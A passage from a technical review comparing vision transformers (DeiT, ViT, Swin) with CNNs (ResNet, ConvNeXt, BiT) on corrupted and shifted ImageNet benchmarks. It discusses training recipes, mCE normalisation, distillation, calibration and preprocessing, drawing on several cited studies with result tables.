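CutMix alone removes the whole gap, so the original gap came almost entirely from training. With CutMix and RandAugment, the ResNet leads DeiT-S by 4.7 points, and against ten patches its accuracy is 34.5%, a lead of 5.6 points. In the fairest comparison, where both networks use all three augmentations, the ResNet leads by only 0.9 points. Bai and colleagues didn't look for the best combination for DeiT-S, so the larger leads may partly reflect that the ResNet was tuned more.

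### Corrupted and unusual images

Bai and colleagues tested robustness to natural noise on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the original textures in pictures but keeps the overall shapes, so a cat might have its usual outline but brushstrokes in place of fur. The table below shows the steps in their search for a better ResNet training recipe. "Strong" augmentation means RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix together.

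| Network | Optimiser and learning-rate schedule | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD, steps | Basic | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | Basic | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | Basic | 76.4 | 3.1 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | Strong | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
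| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | Strong | 76.4 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | AdamW, cosine | Strong | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

DeiT-S beats every ResNet-50 on all three test sets. When both networks use the transformer's full recipe, DeiT-S leads by 7.6 points on ImageNet-C. That recipe uses AdamW, which doesn't suit the ResNet, so a comparison with the ResNet's best recipe, SGD with RandAugment and Mixup, is more informative. Against that ResNet, DeiT-S leads by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, 5.9 on ImageNet-A and 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

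Changing the training recipe cuts the gap on ImageNet-C by more than half, from 9.9 points to 4.3, and the gap on Stylized-ImageNet by a similar share. Bai and colleagues therefore understate the recipe's effect when they conclude that training recipes are not the key to the gap. Most of the gap remains only on ImageNet-A, where the selection of pictures puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

DeiT-S's remaining lead on ImageNet-C is still hard to dismiss. Bai and colleagues chose the best ResNet recipe by its scores on the same test sets, which, if anything, favours the ResNet. Some of RandAugment's operations resemble ImageNet-C corruptions, but both networks were trained with it. The best ResNet is about one point less accurate on clean images, which could explain some of the lead but probably not all of it.

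The best training recipe also depends on the kind of noise. CutMix gives the largest gain against texture patches, but the ResNet that does best on ImageNet-C was trained without it. The ResNet trained with both RandAugment and CutMix is the most robust to patches, but compared with one trained with neither, it is only slightly better on corrupted images and is worse on stylised ones.

A ResNet with roughly twice as many parameters can make up for the transformer's advantage on corrupted pictures. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-101, which has about 45 million parameters, with DeiT's recipe, it came close to DeiT-S but was slightly worse on all three test sets. The project's README, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms as *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, also gives results for the better ResNet recipe. With that recipe, ResNet-101 had a lower error than DeiT-S on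 ImageNet-C (47.35 against 47.99) and did better on Stylized-ImageNet (13.28% against 12.98%), but DeiT-S was still ahead on ImageNet-A (12.21% against 11.49%).

The small networks aren't well matched. DeiT-Mini, with about 10 million parameters, had an ImageNet-C error of 54.68, against 62.65 for ResNet-18 with the better training recipe. But DeiT-Mini was six points more accurate on clean images, so its eight-point lead doesn't come only from better resistance to corruption.

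### Can distillation make a ResNet as robust?

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher. If the teacher gives a picture class probabilities $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Bai and colleagues ran this in both directions:

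| Student | Teacher | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | None | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |

Each student scores much closer to an undistilled network of its own design than to its teacher. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that DeiT's robustness comes from its architecture and can't be passed on to a ResNet. The experiment does show that similar predictions on training pictures don't guarantee similar predictions on corrupted ones, because the student matches its teacher only on the training pictures and its own design can still determine how it handles fog or frost.

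However, both students were trained with DeiT's recipe, which was not the best one for the ResNet. The distilled ResNet's ImageNet-C error of 54.2 is worse than the 52.3 that a ResNet reached with SGD, RandAugment, Mixup and no teacher. Distillation might work better with that recipe.

### A hybrid network and longer training

To test the effect of attention more directly, Bai and colleagues fed the output of a late stage of ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini, creating a hybrid with about 21 million parameters. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet but was less robust than DeiT-S. They conclude that architectures like self-attention are essential for robustness on unusual images.

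These gains are small, and they seem to depend on the choice of ResNet. All three networks in the test were trained with DeiT's recipe. If the ResNet-50 is the one that scored 4.5% on ImageNet-A and 8.2% on Stylized-ImageNet with that recipe, the hybrid scored about 5.6% and 10.7%. The ResNet-50 trained with the better recipe scored 6.3% and 10.8% without any attention. On the same assumption, the hybrid did worse on ImageNet-A than DeiT-Mini alone, which scored 8.2% with half the parameters.

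Bai and colleagues also trained both families for 300 epochs with DeiT's usual recipe, in case the shorter schedule had put one of them at a disadvantage:

| Network | ImageNet-C error | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.3 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.8 | 80.2 | 11.9 | 17.6 |
| DeiT-S | 42.8 | 79.9 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 40.8 | 82.1 | 13.6 | 23.8 |
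| DeiT-B | 38.0 | 81.8 | 17.9 | 27.9 |

With a longer schedule and fuller recipe, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 7.5 points on ImageNet-C, almost the same as its lead after 100 epochs with a shared recipe. DeiT-S is now also more accurate on clean pictures, so ResNet-101 is a fairer comparison, and there the lead is 3.0 points. DeiT-B leads ResNet-200 by 2.8 points. The transformers' advantage holds for larger networks and longer training, but it is modest at equal clean accuracy. The longer schedule and fuller recipe lowered ResNet-50's own error from 55.6 to 50.3, a larger difference than the transformers' lead at equal clean accuracy.

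The choice of optimiser could account for much of the remaining difference. In the 100-epoch tests, switching from SGD to AdamW raised the ResNet's error by 2.4 points. A ResNet-101 trained for 300 epochs with SGD might come close to DeiT-S, but Bai and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Is self-attention the cause?

Together, these tests make it likely that some difference in architecture helps DeiT-S on natural noise. They don't single out attention, because the two networks also differ in several other ways:

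- DeiT-S cuts the picture into separate patches, while the ResNet's filters overlap.
- DeiT-S keeps the same number of patches throughout, while the ResNet shrinks its maps as it goes deeper.
- DeiT-S uses layer normalisation, and the ResNet uses batch normalisation, whose statistics come from the training pictures and may fit corrupted ones badly.
- DeiT-S uses GELU and the ResNet uses ReLU.

The tests on natural noise include no ResNet with GELU, which is the most obvious gap in the design. In the adversarial tests, switching to GELU was enough to bring the ResNet level with DeiT-S.

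Results for the MLP-Mixer also suggest that attention is not the only cause. In Benz and colleagues' tests of released networks, Mixer-B/16, which has no attention, did much better than ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures, although the two networks also differed in size and training. The Mixer shares patches, layer normalisation and GELU with DeiT-S, and any of these could contribute to both networks' results. ConvNeXt, a CNN with several of the same features, offers another way to test their effects.

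### Putting the ImageNet-C scores on one scale

Bai and colleagues call their ImageNet-C measure mCE, but their values, like the scores in *RobustART*, look unnormalised, as if they had not been divided by AlexNet's errors. This matters when comparing their results with those of other studies.

It is possible to check both studies, because AlexNet's errors are public. MMPretrain's *corruption error* module, part of a software library for image classifiers, lists them for all 15 corruptions. They range from 56.5% for changed brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, with an average of 78.9%. A normalised mCE therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly

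$$\text{accuracy} \approx 100 - 0.789 \times \text{mCE}.$$

The formula is approximate because mCE divides by AlexNet's error separately for each corruption before averaging. For Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50, it gives about 39.5%, close to the 39.17% they measured.

The next table shows four studies under both readings. The ResNet-50s in it all have clean accuracies between 75.9% and 76.9%, so their corrupted accuracies should also be similar.

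| Study | Published score for ResNet-50 | Accuracy if the score is not normalised | Accuracy if the score is normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | mCE of 76.7 | 23.3% | about 39.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 − mCE = 23.3 | 23.3% | about 39.5% |
| *RobustART* | 1 − mCE = 41.4 | 41.4% | about 54% |
| Bai and colleagues | mCE of 57.9 | 42.1% | about 54% |

The scores make sense only if those of Benz and colleagues and Liu and colleagues are normalised and the other two are not. Otherwise, two ResNets with ordinary training would be about 15 points more accurate on corrupted images than the one Benz and colleagues tested, despite having nearly the same clean accuracy.

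The README for Bai and colleagues' code supports the same reading. As reproduced by ecosyste.ms, it calls the ImageNet-C result an "error rate" calculated over the noise, blur, weather and digital categories, and doesn't mention AlexNet. It doesn't specify whether each category or each corruption counts equally, but the choice would make little difference. For AlexNet, the two methods give average errors of 79.6% and 78.9%.

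An unnormalised score is the much more likely explanation in both studies, though neither the values nor the README proves it. The mistake wouldn't change the ranking of networks within either study much. It matters when someone compares Bai and colleagues' 57.9 with Benz and colleagues' 76.7 and concludes that one ResNet-50 is far more robust than the other.

### Why RobustART ranks the families differently

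RobustART and Bai and colleagues both describe their comparisons as aligned, but they held different things equal. The table uses the pair of networks from each study for which the contrast is clearest, and adds Benz and colleagues, who compared released networks:

| | *RobustART* | Bai and colleagues | Benz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, DeiT-S | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 |
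| Parameters (millions) | 25, 86 | 25, 22 | 25, 86 |
| Clean accuracy | 76.3%, 66.7% | 76.9%, 76.8% | 76.1%, 81.4% |
| Epochs | 100 for both | 100 for both in the main tests | Not matched |
| Optimiser | SGD, AdamW | SGD, AdamW; also AdamW for both | Not matched |
| Augmentation | Plain for both | Basic, strong; also strong for both | Not matched |
| Extra training images | None | None | None, 14 million |

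Tang and colleagues aligned the training procedure across networks and accepted that some would be badly trained. Bai and colleagues instead matched the networks on size and clean accuracy, and let each use the training recipe it needed to reach that accuracy. RobustART's overall ranking compares networks of similar size, so the size mismatch in this pair overstates the problem. But the ViT's low clean accuracy is a direct result of the plain recipe.

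With all ImageNet-C scores converted to average accuracy, the effect on natural noise is easy to see:

| Study | ResNet-50 | Transformer | ResNet-50, share of clean accuracy kept | Transformer, share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustART* | 41.4% | ViT-B/16: 30.0% | 54% | 45% |
| Bai and colleagues | 42.1% | DeiT-S: 52.0% | 55% | 68% |
| Benz and colleagues | 39.2% | ViT-B/16: 58.9% | 51% | 72% |

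The ResNet's accuracy varies by only three points between the studies, while the transformers' varies by 29. All three studies used a ResNet-50 with much the same basic recipe, but the transformers differed in size, recipe and amount of data, so their results were likely to vary much more. Training can also affect a CNN's accuracy, as the better recipe of Bai and colleagues raised the ResNet-50's corrupted accuracy to 47.7%.

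In the notation used earlier for natural-noise scores, let

$$\Delta(t) = N(\text{transformer},t) - N(\text{CNN},t)$$

be the transformer's lead under recipe $t$. RobustART's plain recipe gives $\Delta = -11.4$ points for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. DeiT's recipe gives $\Delta = +7.6$ points for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in the 100-epoch tests. The two results are compatible if the effect of architecture depends on the recipe, because strong augmentation and regularisation help transformers much more than they help a ResNet. Bai and colleagues didn't test DeiT-S on natural noise without strong augmentation, so they couldn't have seen the reversal. They note that it would have overfitted and lost a good deal of clean accuracy.

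The recipe doesn't explain the whole disagreement. With the full ViT recipe, RobustART's ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% accuracy on clean pictures but only 41.5% on corrupted ones, about ten points below DeiT-S. That looks low for a well-trained ViT, because two others of the same size, also trained on ImageNet alone, did better on corrupted pictures. Liu and colleagues tested one with 75.8% clean accuracy, and its normalised score converts to about 48% on corrupted pictures. Chen and colleagues trained the other with basic augmentation, and it reached 46.6% on a slightly different set of corruptions. The strength of the augmentation could explain RobustART's low score, since two recipes can produce similar clean accuracy and very different robustness.

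The two studies disagree less about attacks than their conclusions suggest. Both find that ordinarily trained transformers resist very small perturbations better than a ResNet does, and that this resistance disappears against larger ones. Bai and colleagues base their opposite conclusion on adversarially trained networks, and for small perturbations that conclusion depends on giving the ResNet a different activation function. RobustART ranks published designs without modifying them, so its ResNets all use ReLU.

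## Newer CNNs and larger training sets on natural corruptions and shifts

Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S outperformed ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but ResNet-50 dates from 2015. By 2022 researchers had built CNNs that use many transformer components but not attention, and had pretrained networks on ten to several hundred times as many images as ImageNet contains. Most of the transformers' lead disappears against the newer CNNs, and between the older designs it depends heavily on the amount of training data.

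### Rebuilding a ResNet with parts of a transformer

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested whether a CNN that adopted everything from DeiT-S except attention could match it on natural noise. They trained all their smaller networks on ImageNet alone for 300 epochs with DeiT's full recipe, and kept the computation per image close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion operations. If the shared recipe favours either architecture, it favours the transformer, because it uses AdamW, which made a ResNet less robust in earlier tests by Bai and colleagues.

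Wang and colleagues built four CNNs, starting from a ResNet with depthwise filters. An ordinary filter processes all the channels of its input, while a depthwise filter processes only one and leaves the mixing of channels to separate one-pixel filters, which keeps the computation for wide filters manageable. The four CNNs differ in the number of channels inside each block and in the position of the depthwise layer. They matched DeiT-S in accuracy on clean pictures (79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8%) but misclassified 47.7% to 50.1% of the ImageNet-C pictures, against 42.8% for DeiT-S.

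These ImageNet-C figures are plain error rates, not AlexNet-normalised mCEs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports an mCE of 53.2 for its smallest network, ConvNeXt-T, which converts to an error rate of about 42%. Wang and colleagues report 41.6% for the same network.

They then replaced the first layers of each CNN with one that cuts the picture into patches, widened the depthwise filters, and removed most of the activation and normalisation layers. The table shows the results for the CNN whose blocks most resemble ConvNeXt's. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes.

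| Changes to the CNN | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 47.9 | 12.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 43.9 | 17.0 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| Fewer layers | 80.5 | 45.0 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| Fewer layers, 11 × 11 filters | 81.4 | 42.9 | 15.8 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| Patches, 11 × 11 filters | 78.0 | 43.7 | 17.2 | 47.1 | 31.2 |
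| Patches, fewer layers | 79.1 | 41.5 | 18.6 | 48.0 | 33.8 |
| All three | 79.2 | 40.9 | 20.2 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| DeiT-S, for comparison | 79.8 | 42.8 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

Patches had the largest effect on corrupted pictures. In the four CNNs, 16-pixel patches lowered the ImageNet-C error by 4.0 to 5.8 points but also reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

Two further tests help explain why. The first layers of a standard ResNet shrink the picture to a quarter of its width with overlapping filters. Four-pixel patches shrink it by the same amount without overlap, but they raised the ImageNet-C error by about a point in three of the four CNNs, so the lack of overlap is not enough. Wang and colleagues also tried a stack of four small, overlapping filter layers that shrinks the picture to a sixteenth of its width, as 16-pixel patches do. The stack worked nearly as well as the 16-pixel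 patches on Stylized-ImageNet, but its errors on ImageNet-C were 46.2% to 49.0%, compared with 42.9% to 44.3% for the patches.

A coarse map thus seems to account for most of the gain on stylised pictures, while the gain on corrupted pictures also depends on a filter that reads a whole patch in one step. Such a filter combines 768 values and might average out some pixel-level noise, but nobody tested that explanation here. The networks with large patches also have extra blocks at later stages to keep the computation equal, and these blocks could contribute to the gains.

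Wider filters generally improved both accuracy and robustness, but the gains shrank as filter size approached 13 × 13. Wider filters also help less when the network uses large patches. In the table, 11 × 11 filters lower the ImageNet-C error by 2.1 points in the network without patches and by only 0.6 in the network with them. Each value in a map of 16-pixel patches summarises 16 × 16 pixels, so even a 3 × 3 filter covers 48 × 48 pixels.

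A standard ResNet block has three filter layers, each followed by a normalisation and an activation. Wang and colleagues kept only one normalisation and one activation per block. The results depended heavily on where the activation was. In the ConvNeXt-like CNN, keeping it after the layer that adds channels gave an ImageNet-C error of 47.3%, slightly lower than before. Keeping it after either of the other two layers gave errors of about 65% and cut clean accuracy to below 69%.

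Removing two of the three normalisation layers then lowered the error from 47.3% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence for the suspicion that batch normalisation works poorly on corrupted images, because the same step in the other three CNNs had effects ranging from a 1.2-point fall in error to a 0.6-point rise.

### The rebuilt ResNets against DeiT-S

The next table compares the four finished CNNs, which Wang and colleagues call Robust-ResNets, with three networks that use a similar amount of computation and with an ordinary ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T's ImageNet-A score comes from *A ConvNet for the 2020s*.

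| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 9.9 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 7.0 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Swin-T | 81.4 | 48.4 | 15.5 | 41.3 | 29.3 | – |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 41.6 | 18.9 | 47.2 | 33.9 | 24.2 |
| Robust-ResNet-DW | 79.4 | 42.3 | 18.6 | 45.9 | 33.0 | 12.3 |
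| Robust-ResNet-Inverted-DW | 79.0 | 42.1 | 19.5 | 45.9 | 32.8 | 11.8 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.2 | 40.9 | 20.2 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 12.5 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 79.9 | 41.6 | 19.3 | 46.0 | 32.8 | 14.0 |

All four CNNs beat DeiT-S on every set except ImageNet-A, but on ImageNet-C they lead by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues trained each CNN with three random seeds, and the average errors were 41.2% to 41.9%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points. That makes a lead over their DeiT-S plausible, but they also chose the CNNs' filter widths and layer positions by looking at the same test sets, and they didn't tune DeiT-S this way. The safest reading is therefore that the CNNs and DeiT-S tie on corrupted pictures. The leads of 4.0 to 6.8 points on ImageNet-R and 3.7 to 6.1 on ImageNet-Sketch are harder to explain by tuning.

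The claim that the three changes work best together is only partly true. On ImageNet-C, one of the four CNNs had a lower error without the reduction in layers (41.1%, against 42.1% with all three changes), and another had a lower error without the wide filters (40.7%, against 41.6%).

DeiT-S stays 5.9 to 8.1 points ahead on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in these pictures are unusually small. When they enlarged the test pictures from 224 to 320 pixels a side, the lead shrank to between 1.3 and 4.6 points. ConvNeXt-T scores better than DeiT-S at the usual 224 pixels, which shows that a CNN doesn't need attention to do well on ImageNet-A. It is also more accurate on clean pictures, which explains some of its advantage.

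The result also holds for networks with about four times the computation. DeiT-B had an ImageNet-C error of 37.9%. Three of the four enlarged Robust-ResNets had errors of 35.1% to 35.6%, and the fourth had 38.8%. This comparison is less controlled because the enlarged CNNs used ConvNeXt's training recipe.

Wang and colleagues also revisited distillation, which had failed to make a ResNet-50 as robust as its DeiT-S teacher. Their Robust-ResNets outperformed the teacher both before and after distillation. Distillation changed their ImageNet-C errors by between −1.1 and +0.3 points, so the experiment gives little reason to think that it transfers robustness to these CNNs either.

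### ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT after the same pretraining

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) argued that matching the training procedure can put one family at a disadvantage, so they instead compared released models that had each been trained with their own recipe. In the main tests, all the networks, including the ConvNeXt and BiT ResNet CNNs, had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. The tests didn't include ImageNet-C, so they cover changes of style, subject and viewpoint more than blur or noise.

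The table gives accuracies. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of ordinary photographs for the same classes.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 74.7 | 59.6 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 50.1 |
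| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 46.0 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 387 | 78.2 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 27.1 | 34.2 |

ConvNeXt-B outperforms Swin-B on all four shifted sets, and the large versions of the two models perform almost equally. The plain ViTs do worse, but the ViT-B/16 weights look poor because the ViT-B/16 that Benz and colleagues tested, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, was more than three points more accurate on clean images.

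Pinto and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B without ImageNet-21k pretraining. With each network's recommended preprocessing, the extra images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 16.8 points on ImageNet-A, 10.7 on ImageNet-R and 10.4 on ImageNet-Sketch. Swin-B gained 15.5, 12.6 and 12.8 points. The pretraining helped both networks by about the same amount, and ConvNeXt-B was ahead on all three sets with or without it. These results suggest that a modern CNN can benefit from extra data as much as a modern transformer can, whereas in RobustART the same pretraining helped a ViT far more than a ResNet-50.

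*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, which introduced ConvNeXt, reports a smaller effect on corrupted images. Pretraining on ImageNet-22K (another name for the same full collection) and using larger images together lowered ConvNeXt-B's mCE only from 46.8 to 43.1, but raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 36.7% to 62.3%. Without extra data, ConvNeXt-B had the same mCE as RVT-B, a transformer of similar size designed for robustness, and did better on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

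### Biases and calibration

Pinto and colleagues tested whether attention helps a network ignore misleading details by making it look at the whole picture. They used pictures that join a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Nearly all the networks kept an accuracy of almost 100% when the photographs were replaced at random, but fell to about 48%, no better than guessing, when the digits were. Both CNNs and transformers had learned the digit, the simpler clue, and ignored the photograph. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, with 95.7% in the first test and 52.8% in the second.

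The background gap measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. It is the difference in accuracy between images with an object pasted onto a background from its own class and images with the object pasted onto a background from a different class. The texture test uses pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and counts how often the network names the shape's class.

Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

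$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

| Network | Background gap (lower is better) | Shape accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, ImageNet-R | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 3.5 | 30.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Swin-B | 4.5 | 27.0 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 30.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 3.6 | 35.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
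| Swin-L | 4.5 | 30.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 4.0 | 47.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 12.0 |

No family is best on every measure. The ConvNeXts depend least on the background, ViT-L/16 depends least on texture, and the Swins depend on texture more than the ConvNeXts do. The ViTs are the best calibrated on clean images and the worst calibrated on ImageNet-A. Swin-B has a larger calibration error on clean images than on ImageNet-R, which may mean that it is underconfident. If so, its error is lower on ImageNet-R partly by luck, because its accuracy falls on harder images towards its already low confidence.

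Pinto and colleagues also measured whether networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, giving a positive score if so and a negative score if the reverse is true. On ImageNet-R, only Swin-L had a positive score, at 36.5%. Slightly different preprocessing changed its score to −25.4% but hardly changed its accuracy. The measure is therefore too unstable to rank architectures on ImageNet-R.

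Their work on ImageNet-O also casts doubt on the usual AUPR score, which treats the 2,000 unfamiliar pictures as the positive class and compares them with 10,000 familiar ones. BiT-R50x1, the smallest BiT, scores 23.3 and ViT-L/16 scores 64.6. If the familiar pictures are the positive class, the scores are 90.2 and 97.9. Random guessing would score about 17 in the first case and 83 in the second, so much of each score reflects the class proportions. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on which class is positive, is 90.6 for ViT-L/16 and 90.0 for ConvNeXt-XL, the largest ConvNeXt. An apparent lead for transformers on ImageNet-O may therefore come from comparing them with small, old CNNs.

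### Older ResNets and ViTs with one, thirteen and 300 million images

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, varied the amount of pretraining data for ViTs and ResNets. They used released models pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million. All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The ViTs had 86 to 632 million parameters and the ResNets 23 to 965 million.

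| Pretraining images | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | ResNets more robust than ViTs of similar size | No ViT lead |
| 12.8 million | Most ViTs ahead | No ViT lead |
| 300 million | ViTs ahead, by more on ImageNet-C | ViTs ahead |

When trained on ImageNet alone, larger ViTs were no more robust than smaller ones. With 300 million training images, robustness rose steadily with model size, and faster for the ViTs. With ImageNet-21k, the ViTs had no such scaling advantage. Most of these differences follow clean accuracy, since networks that did better on clean images usually did better on the shifted sets too.

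The results for the smallest training set agree with RobustART's ranking on both corruptions and adversarial attacks. The ViTs did worse than the ResNets on corrupted images, but they were more robust than ResNets of equal size under PGD with a budget of 1/255. These were the original ViTs, trained without DeiT's strong regularisation, so the training recipe may again explain part of their deficit on corrupted images.

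Bhojanapalli and colleagues also rotated and shifted each image in 2,511 ways and counted a model as failing on an image if it misclassified any version. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets. ViTs with 32-pixel patches did much worse, so large patches have a weakness that doesn't appear in ImageNet-C results.

### How preprocessing changed the comparison with BiT

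Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, also compared ViTs and BiTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ViT-L/16 (305 million parameters) had an mCE of 45.45 and BiT-R101x3 (388 million) had 58.27, which convert to accuracies of about 64% and 54% on corrupted images. ViTs did better on every corruption except contrast changes. The ordinary ResNet baseline had an mCE of 76.7, but it was trained only on ImageNet, so its much higher error isn't evidence about architecture.

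The BiT may have been at a disadvantage in these tests. The published clean accuracies of the two networks are almost equal, at 85.2% for the ViT and 84.7% for the BiT, but Paul and Chen measured 83% and 79% on a sample of 1,000 clean pictures. Preprocessing is a likely reason. Pinto and colleagues' BiT-R101x3 reached 78.2% with standard preprocessing and 84.2% with the settings recommended for it, while the ViT barely changed, scoring 84.4% and 84.3%. If better preprocessing also added six points on corrupted pictures, the ViT's lead on ImageNet-C would shrink from ten points to about four.

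Preprocessing matters even more on ImageNet-A. In tests by Pinto and colleagues, ViT-L/16 beat BiT-R101x3 47.1% to 27.1% with standard settings but lost 46.4% to 53.1% with the recommended ones. The ViT kept a lead of about ten points or more on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so preprocessing doesn't explain all of its advantage.

Paul and Chen report in their abstract that a ViT scores 28.10% on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times as much as "a comparable variant of BiT", while having fewer parameters. Their detailed results imply that this ratio compares ViT-L/16 with BiT-R101x1, which has only 45 million parameters and is smaller than the ViT. The ratio is 2.7 against BiT-R101x3, which is larger than the ViT.

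They credit attention for much of the ViT's robustness. As one piece of evidence, they blanked out random squares in the test pictures. With half of each picture covered, the ViT's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and the BiT's from 79% to 52%, so the ViT kept 73% of its accuracy and the BiT 66%. This difference is modest, and the two networks also differ in training recipe, normalisation and patch size.

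### Fifty-eight networks, and what became of the Mixers

Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, tested 58 networks from many families. They describe the training setup as unified, but they name only eight networks that they trained themselves with a shared framework, among them ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. They used released weights for most of the rest, so neither data nor recipe is equal. Some of their results were as follows:

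| Network | Type | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN | 22.3 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 40.3 |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 35.8 | 51.7 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer | 40.1 | 53.6 | 25.5 | 40.1 |
| MViTv2 | Transformer | 43.1 | 51.9 | 19.2 | 38.1 |
| Swin | Transformer | 39.4 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 34.4 |
| Sequencer | Recurrent network | 35.4 | 48.6 | 16.7 | 35.9 |
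| MLP-Mixer | MLP | 5.8 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 19.3 |

The best CNNs and transformers score similarly on every benchmark except ImageNet-A. Sequencer, which replaces attention with a recurrent layer, scores slightly lower. Rahman and Lee conclude that CNNs are as robust as transformers when both are trained the same way. These scores are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because the networks were trained differently.

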